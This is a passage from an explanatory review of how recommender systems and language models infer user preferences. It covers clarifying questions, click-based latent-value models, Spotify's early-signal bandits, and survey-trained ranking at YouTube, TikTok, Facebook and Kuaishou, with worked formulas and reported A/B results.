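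Left to themselves, models often answer ambiguous requests without asking what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, even when responses that give an answer alongside the question are counted as asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for a company's operating loss carryforward and given a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often pick one year and give a plausible answer that may be wrong.

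The same paper trains a model both to recognise when it should ask and to ask something useful. It scores each question by how much the user's reply helps:

reward = log (probability of the correct answer with the reply / probability without it)

A separate, frozen model calculates both probabilities. If learning the year raises the probability of the correct figure from 50% to 95%, the reward is log 1.9, or about 0.64. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged earns zero. This values information directly, but it requires a known correct answer, such as a figure in a financial table. A request for a good laptop has no such answer, and two people who gave the same replies might still prefer different laptops.

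*When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a checklist of points that the model must resolve before giving its final answer. It also covers requests in which the user confidently states something false. Learning more about what the user wants would not correct the false claim, so the model has to question it.

Asking more often doesn't ensure that an assistant completes the task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks, with 100 sessions per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions but succeeded in only 3%. Anthropic's Claude asked far less often and succeeded in 11%. The models differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking hurt GPT-5.2. Timing may also have mattered, because 72% of first questions across the models came between a quarter and halfway through the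 task, when an agent may already have done work based on a wrong assumption.

The results suggest that models ask too few clarifying questions when a short request lacks a necessary fact. For long tasks, there is too little evidence to tell whether they ask too many, and that evidence comes from office work, not from search or shopping.

*Is That Clear?* tested clarifying questions in realistic conversations and found that they also changed how participants engaged with the assistant's response. One concern behind the study is that people who answer questions may feel understood and so rely more on the response. If so, higher satisfaction ratings after a question would be weak evidence that the answer was better.

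### Whether a stated goal removes objective uncertainty

A search engine faces less uncertainty about its objective than a feed does. A query provides a standard for judging results that is partly independent of clicks, because a trained rater can read "how to reset a router" and judge whether a page explains it. The rater would find it harder to judge what a stranger opening a video app wants to see. Rewording a query is also a fairly clear sign that the first results failed.

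Intent models also represent uncertainty about what the person is trying to achieve, which the bandits and click predictors described earlier leave out. But they consider only a fixed list of intents, and they include no uncertainty about the measure of success. For example, an engine can assign probabilities to whether someone means the car or the animal, but still count a page as helpful whenever it gets a click or a rater's grade of Good.

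Shishkin and colleagues observe that shoppers' search queries often don't specify a brand, model or price, and that raters can hardly judge which of several similar offers a person would prefer. The search engine then has to rely on clicks, much as a feed does.

Some people don't have a settled goal that a clarifying question could uncover. In 7.3% of the interactions with a clarification pane in Bing's logs, people clicked on more than one answer, which suggests they were exploring. Participants in an early interview study said that panes sometimes pointed them to things they hadn't considered.

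The form of a question can also influence the reply. The Bing researchers compared panes that were identical except that two neighbouring answers had swapped places. In panes with three answers, 56% to 58% of the answers got a higher click rate when they were one place further to the left, compared with the 50% expected if position made no difference. The width of an answer on the screen mattered too. Even so, a reply to a clarifying question is better evidence of intent than a guess from the query alone.

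## Treating clicks as evidence of an unobserved preference

A search engine that assigns probabilities to the meanings of "jaguar" treats the query as evidence of a goal it can't observe. A feed can treat clicks the same way. It models whether the user values an item as a hidden variable, uses each action as imperfect evidence about that variable, and ranks items by the probability that the user values them. This comes closer to representing uncertainty about the objective than the methods described so far, because a click no longer counts as a success in itself.

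### Two selves sharing one feed

The approach makes sense only if people often choose things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one feed. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how the impulsive self will behave. Each item brings an average value v until the user has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more. The time spent on an item would have been worth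 W elsewhere. The expected results of a visit are

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they went on to consume after they had had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

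| Content | p | q | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14. They would look equally good in a test that measured only session length, although one raises the value to the user by 4 and the other lowers it by 4. The platform would see engagement climb steadily as p rose, then drop to zero once p passed about 0.91, because a visit would no longer be worth making and the user would stop opening the app.

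Moreish content can still be good for people if they also enjoy it more. Suppose v rises from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user benefits most when p is about 0.68 and a session lasts about 12 items. Sessions are longest, at nearly 30 items, when p is about 0.95, but the user gains nothing from them. Engagement can also be misleading without impulsive behaviour, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

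Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to tell which kind of content it has. It could survey people after their visits and check whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. It could ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare their answers with the time they actually spent. It could count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a bad sign. It could also suggest breaks. People who still want to watch will continue, while many of those who were staying on impulse will leave.

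Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit this theoretical model to any platform's data. It assumes that people correctly foresee how much time they will waste, and it leaves out habit formation. It also assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, which is useful because it shows that misreading behaviour can do harm even without a profit motive.

### How much a click reveals

Suppose a user values half of all items and clicks on 30% of the items they value and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 items, they click on 150 that they value and 100 that they don't. A click therefore raises the probability that they value an item from 50% to 60%. The absence of a click lowers it to about 47%.

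Maximising clicks serves the user poorly in this case, since 40% of clicks go to items the user doesn't value. The problem can be worse than these averages suggest. Suppose a quarter of the unvalued items are clickbait, and the user clicks on 50% of the clickbait and 10% of the rest. The average click rate for unvalued items is still 20%, but a system that ranked items only by click rate would put the clickbait above everything the user values.

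Now add a "see less often" button, which the user presses for 2% of the items they don't value and 0.1% of those they do. Assume for simplicity that clicking first makes no difference to these rates. Each action multiplies the odds that the user values the item:

odds after both actions = prior odds × (30%/20%) × (0.1%/2%) = 1 × 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075

If a user clicks and then presses the button, the probability is therefore about 7%. If the user clicks and doesn't press it, the probability only rises from 60% to about 60.5%. A press is very informative, but people press the button so rarely that the system still has little evidence about most items.

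The harder problem is that the platform has no record of which items the user valued, so it can't look up the 30% and 20% click rates. It sees only that the user clicked on 25% of items. The log would look the same if the user clicked on 20% of valued items and 30% of the others, in which case a click would be evidence against value. The button can settle this if the platform knows its press rates, 0.1% for valued items and 2% for the others. In the example, the user would press it for 0.86% of the items they click, which is possible only if they value 60% of those items.

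### Twitter's latent-value model

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied this reasoning to notifications on Twitter, such as an alert that several friends had liked a post. They used a latent-variable model, in which an unobserved quantity (whether the user valued the notification) helps to explain observed behavior, including clicks, replies, reposts, time spent looking at the post and turning notifications off.

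An anchor signal is an action whose relationship to value the designer assumes in advance. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it for a notification they value. Their method also needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else a person has done, pressing the button is more likely for one kind of notification than for the other.
- No other action depends on the press, which usually comes last.
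- Once someone has pressed the button, what they did beforehand reveals nothing more about whether they valued the notification.

The model also needs an estimate of how often people open or click notifications they value. Milli and colleagues made one by comparing notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. The assumption is crude, and they warn that the estimate is rough. If Twitter had tuned its algorithm to attract clicks, some of the extra clicks on chosen notifications would come from clickbait, and the model would count them as signs of value.

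They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The first version treated all actions as independent once value was known. It gave mostly negative probabilities, which are impossible. The second version accounted for the fact that some actions require others, such as opening a notification before replying to the post. It still implied that a click made it less likely that the user valued the notification, because people tend to click through to a post before deciding that they want fewer like it and pressing the button. The final version included this link. The table shows the estimated probability of value after each action, starting from 50%.

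| Action | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 31.6% | 65.2% |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 44.2% | 68.5% |
| Watching a video | 25.4% | 77.2% |
| Following a link | 32.0% | 83.6% |
| Replying | 57.0% | 93.2% |
| Looking at the post for over 12 seconds | 24.5% | 94.8% |

The final model also accounts for combinations of actions. If someone opens a notification from their home screen and then spends a long time in the app, the estimate is 90.6%. If they were already in the app when they clicked, the estimate for the same long visit is only 64.1%, presumably because the notification had less to do with the visit. An ordinary value formula can't make this distinction because its weights are fixed.

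These results are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Milli and colleagues judged the model mainly by whether its estimates matched their expectations, and they had already revised it because an earlier version's estimates did not. They did have a good independent reason for the revision, since the data showed that people usually clicked first. The 93.2% estimate for replies may be too high because some people reply in anger at a post, and unless they also press the button, the model has little basis for distinguishing those replies from others.

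Milli and colleagues did not report changes in engagement, which was not what they aimed to measure. They suggest checking the estimates against surveys and tracking whether more people complain or leave once the estimates determine what they see, but they did neither in this study. They write that they implemented the approach on Twitter, but they describe fitting a model to logged data. They report no live test in which the estimates determined which notifications people received, so the paper doesn't establish that Twitter used the model in production.

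The model represents uncertainty about whether a person values each item, but not about what counts as value. The designer defines that by choosing the anchor and which actions can influence which others. Milli and colleagues considered using likes as the anchor, for instance, but people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

### Predicting long-run listening at Spotify

Another approach is to choose an outcome that people are less likely to produce on impulse. Spotify uses the number of days someone listens to a podcast during the 60 days after discovering it. A new show would therefore be two months old before Spotify could tell whether people kept listening.

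*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), which extends the first *Impatient Bandits* paper (2023), describes a way to estimate listening over 60 days before all the data are in. A Bayesian filter starts with a prior based on how people listened to earlier shows, including how listening on each day relates to listening on later days. The filter updates its 60-day estimate as each day's data arrive.

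Suppose past shows averaged 3 active days per listener over 60 days, with a standard deviation of 1 day between shows, and the correlation between a show's first-week listening and its 60-day total is 0.8. If a new show's first week is two standard deviations above average, the filter's estimate would be 3 + 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 4.6 active days, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 days. Data from later weeks would reduce that standard deviation further.

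Zhang and colleagues proved that early signals of this kind lower the upper bound on regret for Thompson sampling. The bound shrinks by the same factor as the remaining standard deviation, so in this example it would be 60% of the bound for a system that waited. In their simulations with data on 200 real podcasts, an algorithm that relied on whether listeners came back the next day kept choosing poor shows. One that waited for complete results did about as badly until day 60. The filter did nearly as well as a hypothetical algorithm that had all 60 days of data at once. With an uninformative prior, however, it did no better than the algorithm that waited, so the method depends on good records of similar shows.

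Spotify then tested the filter on a shelf of podcasts that were new to the user. The system ranked each show by

score = probability of trying the show × expected active days over the next 60 days

A show that 10% of people would try and then play on 3 days scores 0.3, so it ranks below a show that only 6% would try but then play on 6 days, which scores 0.36. Both groups in the A/B test used this formula. The control group's system could learn the number of days played only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and it used a standard value for newer shows. The treatment group's system used the filter.

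| Change per recommendation seen | Recent releases | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners trying the show | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

The two-month test involved hundreds of millions of users. Recent releases appeared about as often in both groups, so the gain came from choosing better releases and matching them to the right listeners. After further tests, Spotify used a version of the method for all its users. The evidence for this method is much stronger than the evidence for the Twitter model.

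Despite the paper's title, the live test ranked shows by the mean of the posterior instead of using Thompson sampling, because deliberate exploration was not a priority for the team running the test. The results therefore show the benefit of using early evidence well, but not whether exploring would have added anything.

The filter also models uncertainty only about future listening. Its goal is 60-day listening, so a podcast that someone plays every day out of habit but would rather give up counts as a great success. Still, the number of days people return is probably a better goal than minutes in a single session. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to come back, while the impulsive self can only prolong a visit.

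### Inferring value from return visits

Some researchers have built models around this difference between staying and returning. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model of when events occur. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe the system as using the timing of users' returns to assess whether its recommendations match their reflective preferences.

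*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a simple model of how an item's hidden utility affects behaviour. People use the platform more often after getting an item whose utility is above a threshold, and less often after getting one below it. Someone who keeps getting items below the threshold eventually leaves. The model adds a second hidden variable, interest, which falls during long use, so a well-timed break could keep someone coming back for longer. The model is designed to increase long-term engagement, and it includes the user's utility mainly because utility affects engagement.

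Return visits are imperfect evidence of what people want. People return out of habit as well as by choice, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habits may account for much overuse. Links that friends share elsewhere can also bring people to a platform before they have decided whether to visit it. And one return follows dozens of items, so working out which of them contributed to it takes a great deal of data.

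### Whether reflective answers are truer

All these methods give special weight to considered choices, whether pressing a button, answering a survey or deciding to return. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones, and their results don't test this assumption. Someone who says they want more serious news and then watches comedy every evening may lack self-control, or they may enjoy comedy and have described the person they would like to be. People give up more time to watch something than to answer a question about it.

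In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with those sources significantly more.

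In interviews, participants arranged posts for one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by total engagement did, and most participants preferred their own version. Both kinds of feed had a similar mix of political views, so asking people what they want doesn't necessarily produce an echo chamber.

This supports the idea that people's stated wishes reveal something that engagement doesn't, but it doesn't show how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded the four people who showed no gap. They also defined a gap loosely, as engaging with a low-quality post and giving that type of post no more than one coin. With ten coins to divide among eight posts, even someone with no strong preference would give most posts a single coin. Choosing what a fictional person ought to read also differs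 from choosing what to read oneself.

The interviews also show how reflective choices can go wrong. Two participants wanted to build an educational and trustworthy feed, but didn't know which news sources were reliable and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Others pointed out that many people have no strong preferences about news, or that their preferences change from day to day. Even when people state their preferences accurately, following them can have drawbacks for society. In an audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced angry content but might reinforce existing views.

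The best reply is that a system can treat both clicks and stated preferences as inconclusive evidence. Kim and colleagues themselves present ranking by stated preferences as a complement to engagement. In the earlier example, suppose the platform also asks whether the user wants more items like this one, and the user says yes for 70% of the items they value and 40% of the others. A click and a "yes" give a 72% probability that the user values the item. A click and a "no" give 43%, which is a reason to look for more evidence, such as whether the user comes back.

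This reply still requires someone to decide how reliable each signal is, just as someone has to choose the weights in a value formula. A person who trusts behaviour more than surveys would choose different percentages. The calculation also treats the click and the survey answer as separate evidence, as naive Bayes would, so if an attractive headline causes both, the system will become too confident that the user values the item.

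## Asking about single items and predicting everyone's answers

Platforms almost never have a survey answer to weigh against a click. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a reply, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms therefore train a model on the answers they do get and use it to predict what each person would say about every candidate video.

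YouTube was early to predict users' survey answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues on how YouTube makes these predictions with a deep neural network and uses them in ranking. In 2021 Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote that the company had trained a model "to predict potential survey responses for everyone". According to Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*, YouTube sends millions of surveys a month but often gets too few answers about any one video to tell its creator anything useful.

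YouTube now tells users that rating videos in surveys helps its system "understand satisfaction, not just watch time". It tells creators that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. YouTube doesn't say in either description how it weighs predicted ratings against predicted watch time.

The practice has spread beyond YouTube. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using item-level surveys, in which they ask a user about one specific item.

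### Collecting answers and correcting for silence

The platform first picks views at random and shows a question during or just after the video. Random selection has an advantage over relying on likes and "not interested" buttons, because a small fraction of users accounts for most of that activity. It also makes surveys harder to manipulate, because users can't choose when they receive one.

Even a random sample of views covers only videos that the ranker showed, so the answers contain little information about the videos it left out. Some companies narrow the sample further. Kuaishou, for example, asks only people who have watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, to make sure they have seen enough to judge, so its survey misses the videos that people swipe away at once.

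The next step is to correct for people who don't reply. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does this. One model predicts the probability that a person who sees a survey will submit an answer, using features such as how many surveys that person has answered before. Each answer then gets a weight of

1 / probability of answering

This is the inverse propensity scoring used earlier to evaluate bandits, except that the weights come from each user's probability of replying instead of the system's probability of choosing an item. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Heavy users reply 10% of the time and 80% of their answers are favourable, while light users reply 2% of the time and 50% of their answers are favourable. The platform receives 120 answers, and 90 of them (75%) are favourable. After weighting, the favourable answers count as 80/0.1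 + 10/0.02 = 1,300 out of 2,000, which gives a corrected figure of 65%.

At TikTok, the correction raised the satisfaction model's AUC from 0.742 to 0.766. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Among the quarter of people least likely to reply, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855. This second result is less certain than it looks, because the test can use only people who replied, and people in that group seldom do.

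The weights will also be wrong if annoyance with a video itself prompts people to reply, because two users with identical records will then have different chances of answering but get the same weight. Another problem, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that some people may tap an answer at random.

Once a model has learned to predict the answers, TikTok adds its output to the ranking score:

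final score = Σ wᵢ × P(answer i) + other scores

The other scores come from predicted actions such as likes and follows. TikTok predicts several survey answers separately and gives each its own weight. One survey asks whether people liked a video, and the model predicts the chance that someone would answer "I don't like it". Another asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, whether it is sexually suggestive, hateful, spammy or uninteresting.

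### Facebook's interest survey for Reels

In January 2026, Meta described one of these systems in unusual detail. Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to answer "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for sampling and non-response, and reduces each to a yes or a no. It then trains the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model to predict the probability of a yes.

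Thousands of answers a day are far too few to train a large ranking network from scratch. Facebook's main ranker, however, has already learned from a vast number of likes, shares and views. The UTIS model is a small layer that takes the main ranker's predictions as inputs, along with some new features describing the user's behaviour and the video. A layer of this kind can be as simple as a logistic regression:

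P(yes) = σ(b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Here each p is one of the main ranker's predictions or another feature, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The sum inside the brackets looks like a value formula, but the company fits the weights to people's answers instead of choosing them. If videos that people are likely to share tend to get poor ratings, sharing will get a low or negative weight, whatever the product team believes about it.

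Facebook had previously guessed people's interests from the clusters of videos they engaged with. Lv, Hogg and colleagues warn in the abstract of the underlying paper (ACM RecSys, *Wednesday Poster Session*) that such rules easily fall into the ranking feedback loop. The table compares the old rule with the UTIS model on survey answers.

| Measure | Old rule | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
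| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test really matched people's interests. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rule would have picked out about 369 and been right about 178 of them, while the UTIS model would have picked out about 411 and been right about 260. This is a large improvement over a very weak rule. Predicting that no video matched would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The comparison also leaves out Facebook's full ranking formula, which may have been better than the old rule at finding matches.

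Facebook adds the prediction as an input to the value formula in the final ranking stage, modestly boosting videos with a high predicted match and demoting those with a low one. Earlier, it uses the prediction to revise each person's interest profile and find more candidates that fit. It also trains some retrieval models to imitate the UTIS model's predictions, so mistakes in those predictions can affect which videos reach the ranker.

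In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention, more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

The ratings are good evidence that the predictions also work for people who never answered a survey. They are weaker evidence that people were better off, because Meta judged the model with the same kind of question it was trained on. Ratings and engagement also rose together, so Facebook never had to choose between them. If a test improved ratings but people watched less, Facebook's decision about whether to keep the change would show how much it values the answers apart from engagement.

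### How accurate the predictions are

One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If both followed bell curves, a video in the better half of the predictions would have a 56% chance of getting an above-average answer, compared with 44% for one in the worse half. A video in the top tenth would have a 64% chance. These advantages are small for any single video, but they add up over the many videos chosen for a feed. Even an excellent model would have a correlation below 1, because a person's answer about a video depends partly on mood and chance.

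Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied between kinds of content, such as cats and politics, and between users. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), written partly by Instagram staff, explains why extrapolation is hard. A model has to find people who resemble the respondents, but two people can live in the same place or share a hobby and still want different videos.

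A model can also predict survey answers well without being much use for ranking. The three most important inputs to TikTok's satisfaction model were the user's language, region and device. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from knowing who tends to give favourable answers, which doesn't help choose between two videos for the same person. Hardly anyone answers enough surveys to measure accuracy within each person's feed, so Yu and colleagues used likes, shares and favourites as substitutes for favourable answers. The model's AUC on this test was 0.72, compared with 0.77 on the real answers across all users, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Using engagement to check the model is also awkward, because the model is meant to capture what engagement misses.

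Kuaishou and Meta each tried to show that their survey measured something real, but they looked for opposite results. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou took it as a good sign that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying. Researchers at Meta were instead encouraged that one of its surveys shared little information with likes, comments and other engagement. Both arguments have some force, because a survey is hard to trust if it has no relation to behaviour but adds nothing if it matches behaviour perfectly.

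### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry, or between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Survey designers sometimes prefer to ask about people in general because respondents may be reluctant to admit things about themselves.

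Several participants also found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, partly because the questions are easy to agree with. Most people who have just watched a video to the end will say it was worth their time, whether they found it mildly pleasant or the best thing they saw all week. If 90 out of 100 people answer 4 or 5 and the platform counts both as a yes, the model has only ten unfavourable answers to learn from and no way to learn the difference between a decent video and a superb one.

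YouTube addressed this by offering more positive options. A 2018 survey used "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", so that someone who merely liked a video would pick the second-lowest option. Facebook's interest question, with options from "not at all" to "a great deal", may also set a higher bar. The offline results imply a 39% share of real matches, which suggests that the answers are not all near the top of the scale, although that figure depends on where Meta divided it.

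A company can strongly influence what its users appear to want by choosing how a survey question is worded. Multiple platforms at the workshop had tried different wordings to find a question whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can look for "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may well be a good aim, but in that case the company started with the aim and found a survey question to fit it.

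### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta has also looked for the question that best predicts retention. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The study collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries during December 2024 and January 2025, and a similar number for each of two older questions, whether a video was worth the person's time and whether it matched their interests. Unlike Kuaishou, Meta also surveyed people who had skipped the video.

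They then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day, first from 28 days of behaviour and other data, and then from the same data plus one survey answer. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Survey answer added | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
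| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

A gain of five percentage points from a single answer is striking, but the answer may reveal more about the person than about the video. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say "very likely" about almost anything they see there. The 28 days of data should account for much of that habit, though people also know things about their plans for tomorrow that the logs don't contain.

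Facebook uses the interest question in the table for Reels, and Meta says that ranking by the predicted answers improved retention. The two findings are compatible, because showing people slightly better videos every day may bring more of them back even if a person's answer about one video barely predicts whether they will return tomorrow.

To use the return question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the clear answers. They left out people who chose the neutral option because including them made the model worse. The ranker then adjusts each video's score according to p, the predicted probability of a favourable answer:

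- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise it leaves the score alone.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, three videos that all start with a score of 0.40 and have predictions of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20 would end up at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.31. Meta set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost. It aimed for 60% of demoted videos to deserve the demotion, so about two in five demoted videos would have received a favourable answer.

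A 14-day A/B test gave these results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The paper labels the changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages are more plausible, since sessions per user is a count. The gain in sessions is tiny and its interval barely excludes zero, even though the whole purpose of the question was to predict whether users would return. The falls in reports and "not interested" feedback are much clearer. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish longer-run value to users.

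### Training the ranker on the answers

Kuaishou uses survey answers to change the main ranker itself, rather than adding a predicted answer to a formula. This is difficult because the behavioural data outnumber the answers by thousands to one, so the survey would hardly affect a network trained on both.

The method of Li and colleagues at Kuaishou gives the survey its own small network, attached to the main one. Survey answers update only this small network, and behavioural data update only the main one, so neither can overwrite what the other has learned. A further training step connects them. It takes pairs of videos in which one got a better survey answer than the other, and pushes the main ranker to prefer the better one by a wider margin than the survey network does. The full training objective is

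total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

where training tries to make the total as small as possible. When someone opens the app, only the main ranker's score counts.

In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both, and Kuaishou's measure of how often people used the app over seven days rose by 0.04%. The company has since deployed the system. This approach lets survey answers influence everything the ranker learns, but someone still has to choose how much they count, now by setting λ₁ and λ₂ instead of the weights in the value formula.

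In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using item-level surveys in ranking helps retention, though multiple platforms had told them privately that at least one of their survey models was correlated with retention. Tests at Meta and Kuaishou now provide some evidence, as does a 0.01% rise in long-term retention from an improved version of TikTok's survey model. All the published gains are small, and companies are more likely to publish tests that succeed.

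### A predicted answer is still a point estimate

Surveys give a ranker information that engagement lacks. Arcamona and colleagues mention people who engage with a post just to let a friend know they have seen it, and a survey question can distinguish that from real interest. But these four systems use the answer as one more predicted response in the ranking. None of them takes the uncertainty of its predictions into account when ranking videos, although survey models have far less data than click models, so their predictions should usually be more uncertain. The bandit methods described earlier could supply a measure of that uncertainty.

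Meta's return model also doesn't account for how uncertain its predictions are. Its rule would boost a video with a prediction of 0.80 however few answers supported it. The rule leaves scores alone when p falls between 0.38 and 0.76, and Bakhshi and colleagues describe those predictions as uncertain, but a middling prediction isn't necessarily an uncertain one.

Uncertainty about the objective also remains. The systems at Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou treat a good survey answer as a goal in itself, with a weight that the company sets. A latent-value model, like the one fitted to Twitter's notifications, would instead treat the answer as evidence about whether the person values the video.

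Companies often judge a survey question by whether it serves their own goal. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict return, and Yu and colleagues support TikTok's satisfaction survey partly by noting that its results correlate strongly with the number of daily users. A survey chosen this way can mislead when people return out of habit. Someone who wants to use an app less but expects to fail would honestly answer that they are very likely to return, and the ranker would score the video higher as a result.

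A system that modeled its uncertainty about what people want would also have a reason to choose its survey questions rather than pick them at random. Random surveys cover videos whose ratings are easy to predict as often as videos whose ratings the model can barely predict. Some workshop participants thought platforms might need to collect extra answers where their models did badly. A platform could do this without biasing its data if it logged the probability of asking each question and divided each answer's weight by both that probability and the probability of a reply.

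## Buttons, settings and written instructions

User controls let people state a preference without being asked, and change what they see in future. People can press "not interested", choose topics in a menu or, on some services, type a request to the feed. Controls are always available, whereas a survey reaches only the people a platform chooses, at a time it chooses. But people mostly use controls when something has annoyed them, so the platform learns little about everything else they see.

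### How a control changes the ranking

Some services ask for preferences at sign-up. TikTok asks new users which topics interest them, as Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of how far people can control its feed. The chosen topics work like a prior, giving the system an initial estimate of a user's interests during the cold start. They should matter less as behaviour accumulates.

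Kaplan and colleagues skipped the sign-up question on their TikTok test accounts, searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it. They then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching only those on the topic. Between 38% and 45% of the 200 were on topic, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped every video. A choice made at sign-up could therefore lose most of its influence within a few hundred videos, as behaviour accumulates.

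Pressing a "not interested" button can directly hide the video, its creator or similar videos from the user's own feed. The press can also become training data for a model that predicts such presses, like the one in X's value formula, and so slightly demote similar posts for other people.

Cunningham and colleagues report that some people exploit that second effect by blocking or reporting posts strategically, to push them down for everyone. Some platforms respond by limiting how much these signals count, or by using a trust score for each user to decide whether that user's report demotes a post at once or goes to a human reviewer.

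### How few people use controls

Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of their users actively use controls other than following accounts. In 2022, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. A Facebook analysis from the same year found that people gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

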